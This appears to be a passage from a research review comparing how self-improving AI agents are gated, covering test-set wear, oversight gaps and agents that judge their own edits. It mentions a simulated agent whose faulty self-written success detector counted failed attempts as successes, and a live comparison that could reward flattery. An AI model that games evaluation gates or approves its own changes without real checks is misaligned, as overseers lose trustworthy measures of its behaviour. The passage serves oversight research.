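Many self-improving systems change only the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and program code around a model. *CoTrace* (2026) changes both the harness and the weights of an agent that carries out command-line tasks and has nine billion weights. It tests one change at a time and adopts the change if the agent then solves more of 102 fixed tasks than before. Under this rule, the agent went from 78 solved tasks to 88 with supervised fine-tuning. A version with reinforcement learning reached 90, and the rule then rejected a candidate that solved 85. Repeated runs of the same agent differ by about two tasks, so a gain of one or two tasks may be due to chance.

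In one *CoTrace* experiment, the training data for each round were 149 to 308 successful attempts collected under several candidate harnesses, and the gate rejected every model trained on them. Training on 30 to 50 successful attempts that matched the harness in use added six solved tasks over the whole run. The data used to train the rejected models were all verified solutions, so a reviewer who checked them for correctness would have had no reason to object.

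Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a stricter process for the weights of a customer-service model at a food-delivery company. The model learns from its own failures in production, each paired with a verified repair. A candidate has to pass several checks:

1. It handles simulated cases based on the current business policies, in a test that stays fixed once built.
2. An inspection of the resulting conversations looks for failures, and the combined score must at least equal the deployed version's.
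3. A live comparison with the outside model that the company wants to replace, GPT-5.4, must confirm the result.
4. A person approves the release.

Over five updates, the share of conversations with a failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above it. The live comparison could reward flattery, as OpenAI's A/B test did, but the inspection checks for failures independently of what users like.

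*CARE* describes another case in which reading the data would not have been enough. The team used three methods to train on the same small set of repairs. Supervised fine-tuning collapsed during training. Preference optimization produced a model that immediately handed customers over to a human and passed 15.1% of the simulated cases. The team deployed a form of self-distillation, which produced a model that passed 94.1%.

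*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combines reading and testing to approve changes to the harness, while the model's weights stay fixed. A language model first reads each proposed change and rejects it if it copies failed questions and their answers into the harness, or if it adds more than five worked examples to a file. The change then has to do at least as well as the current version on a batch of 40 tasks, and may lose at most one task on each of the two previous batches. The final agent scored 86.9% on questions about cloud networks with the reading step and 80.1% without it. This result comes from one dataset and one model, but it makes sense, because a copied answer raises the score on the tasks it came from and a reader can spot the copying immediately.

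In *VACE*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) alternate between training the weights and revising the harness. They accept a harness revision only if it raises the score on a validation set, but apply no such test to weight updates. Of 44 revisions, 25 raised the score, 17 lowered it and two left it unchanged. One of the two validation sets has only 53 questions, and one revision was accepted for getting two more of them right. The score on that set peaked at 60.37% and ended at 47.17%. Since any harness revision that lowers the measured score is rejected, the decline must come from the weight updates or from noise in the measurements.

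Other rules differ mainly in how they treat small changes and losses. *NIOCIS* (2026) retrains a router, the component that picks the next step for a tool-using agent, and accepts any update that doesn't lower the score by more than half a point. It refused 13 of 40 updates, and 6 of the 27 it accepted had scored slightly lower than their predecessors. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) revises an agent's playbook of written instructions and requires the net gain to exceed the total loss on items that got worse, which on pass-or-fail tasks means more than twice as many wins as losses. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) updates robot policies, the models that turn a robot's observations into movements. It accepts an update outright only if the gain is at least 1.5 times the half-width of a 95% interval, and sends smaller gains to a second, paired test.

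Applied to the invented example, these rules give different verdicts:

| System | What the rule governs | Verdict on 14 wins and 6 losses |
|---|---|---|
| *CoTrace* | Weights and harness | Accept |
| *NIOCIS* | A trained router | Accept |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written instructions | Accept |
| Fan and colleagues | Weights | Accept if the targeted failure clearly fell |
| *CARE* | Weights | Go on to a live comparison and human approval |
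| *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* | Robot policies | Run a second, paired test |

### Whether a strict gate is worth its cost

When a gate wrongly refuses an update, the agent loses a chance to learn. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, describes a study of this problem by Ma and Wu (2026), who used a simple synthetic pushing task. They applied two gates to the same stream of candidate updates. The gate with a conservative confidence bound admitted none, while the gate based on paired results admitted 31.6%, using 2,000 episodes per stage. In separate runs, where each decision affected what the agent learned next, the agent learned better when it adopted every update than when it used either gate.

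Conservative bounds of this kind assume only that the scores lie within a known range, so they allow for far more noise than there usually is. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, would require a gain of about 5.5 points at 2,000 episodes. If tasks flipped as often as in the invented example, two standard errors would be only about 1.2 points. An update that adds one or two points could never pass the Hoeffding test, however many such updates the agent proposed.

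Adopting every update can work well if most help a little and later ones can correct occasional mistakes. Ma and Wu's training replayed earlier experience, which probably made serious forgetting less likely. Gates do better where bad proposals are common. In *VACE*, the gated system beat a version that kept every harness revision by 4.6 points on one benchmark and 7 points on the other. Luo and colleagues describe two similar results from simulated robots. In one, accepting every harness revision made an agent worse within a few rounds, while accepting only those that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%. In the other, a system called Robo-COP reached 73.8% by adopting fine-tuned weights only after verifying an improvement, compared with 65.8% for fine-tuning on a fixed schedule.

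All of these studies measure success at the task. An overseer who worries about safety may reasonably accept slower learning than Ma and Wu's result supports, because a single harmful update can be worse than many missed improvements. But a gate that rejects every update is no better than a ban on updates, and it takes more resources to run. An overseer can check for this by testing the gate on a few updates known to help.

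### How a test set wears out

A test set becomes less reliable each time its results help decide which update is kept. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a gate that accepts any higher score on a fixed set lets inferior updates through because of sampling noise and overfitting from reusing the set. The two reinforce each other. Suppose an agent proposes 20 useless edits, each of which flips the results of 20 of 256 tasks at random. On average, the best of them will appear to gain a little over three percentage points, about as much as the edit in the invented example. *SAGE* (2026) calls this the optimizer's curse. A two-standard-error rule only delays the problem, since with 30 useless proposals there is about an even chance that at least one will pass.

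The score on a reused test set also becomes a poor measure of progress. *CoTrace* reports a rise from 78 to 88 on the same 102 tasks that decided every promotion, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. In a benchmark that Luo and colleagues describe, coding agents improved robots' scores on tests the agents could query, but the scores were 19 to 41 points lower, out of 100, on hidden variations. Some of that drop may be because the variations were harder.

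Fan and colleagues' reserved tasks become less reliable as a test with reuse, though only slowly, because the agent sees their results once per night and can't edit anything afterward. If the 300 reserved tasks stay the same, any two confirmations with 256 tasks share at least 212 of them. Before the held-out comparison, Fan and colleagues had already tested the same edit with eight seeds per task and used what they learned to plan the larger test. They fixed the larger test's tasks, seeds and main measure before running it, and the result is strong enough that one earlier look hardly matters, though a hundred nights of earlier looks would matter a great deal.

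An overseer can replace the test tasks regularly or keep a second set that is rarely used. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* includes a locked evaluation that nobody reads until the run ends. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) forbids adopting any update based on old tests alone. *CARE* rebuilds its simulation from the latest business policies and takes its training failures and test cases from separate sources. New tasks make scores harder to compare over time, so the overseer has to run the previous model on them too.

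### What the gates leave out

Most of these rules count completed tasks, and an agent can complete more tasks while becoming less honest or less careful. *CARE* has a mild example. After its initial training on past conversations, the model completed many more simulated cases than the base model. A rule that counted only completed cases would have approved it, although inspection also found more failures in its conversations.

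Fan and colleagues' edit changed the length of replies and also made the agent second-guess itself less. The share of replies without "Wait", "However" or "Actually" rose from 42% to 48%. In a simulated kitchen, this saves steps. Elsewhere, a second thought may stop a model from deleting the wrong file or following a harmful instruction. All the measures in the study come from household tasks, so nobody knows whether the edit made such mistakes more likely. Even a perfect score on 256 safety tests would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1.2%, by the rule of three.

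A net gain can also hide losses that matter. The six tasks that the edit breaks in the invented example might be unrelated accidents, or they might all involve the stove, and the average would be the same. *SAGE*, which governs edits to an agent's written skills, therefore compares results task by task and penalizes losses more heavily than it rewards gains. Luo and colleagues likewise recommend a regression check for each task alongside the overall score. An overseer could rerun the six broken tasks with new seeds to see which failures persist, then read the transcripts of those failures.

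Finally, Fan and colleagues' agent decides whether to accept its own edits. The framework picks the reserved tasks and takes the measurements, so the agent can't invent a good result. The agent followed its instructions on all four nights, but nothing in the procedure forces it to, and each accepted edit becomes part of the model that decides on the next one.

An agent that also writes its own tests can fail badly without intending to cheat. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot agent that saved a faulty program for detecting success. The program counted 699 later attempts as successes, but 91% of them had failed. The agent's final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two other runs without the program.

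*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* uses a fixed program, instead of the agent, to accept or reject each change. The agent can't edit the criteria, and an automated check covers all 72 combinations of inputs the program can receive. With this gate, a small model raised its held-out accuracy from 20% to 70%. A fixed program could also have applied Fan and colleagues' rule, and on these four nights it would have made the same decisions as the agent.
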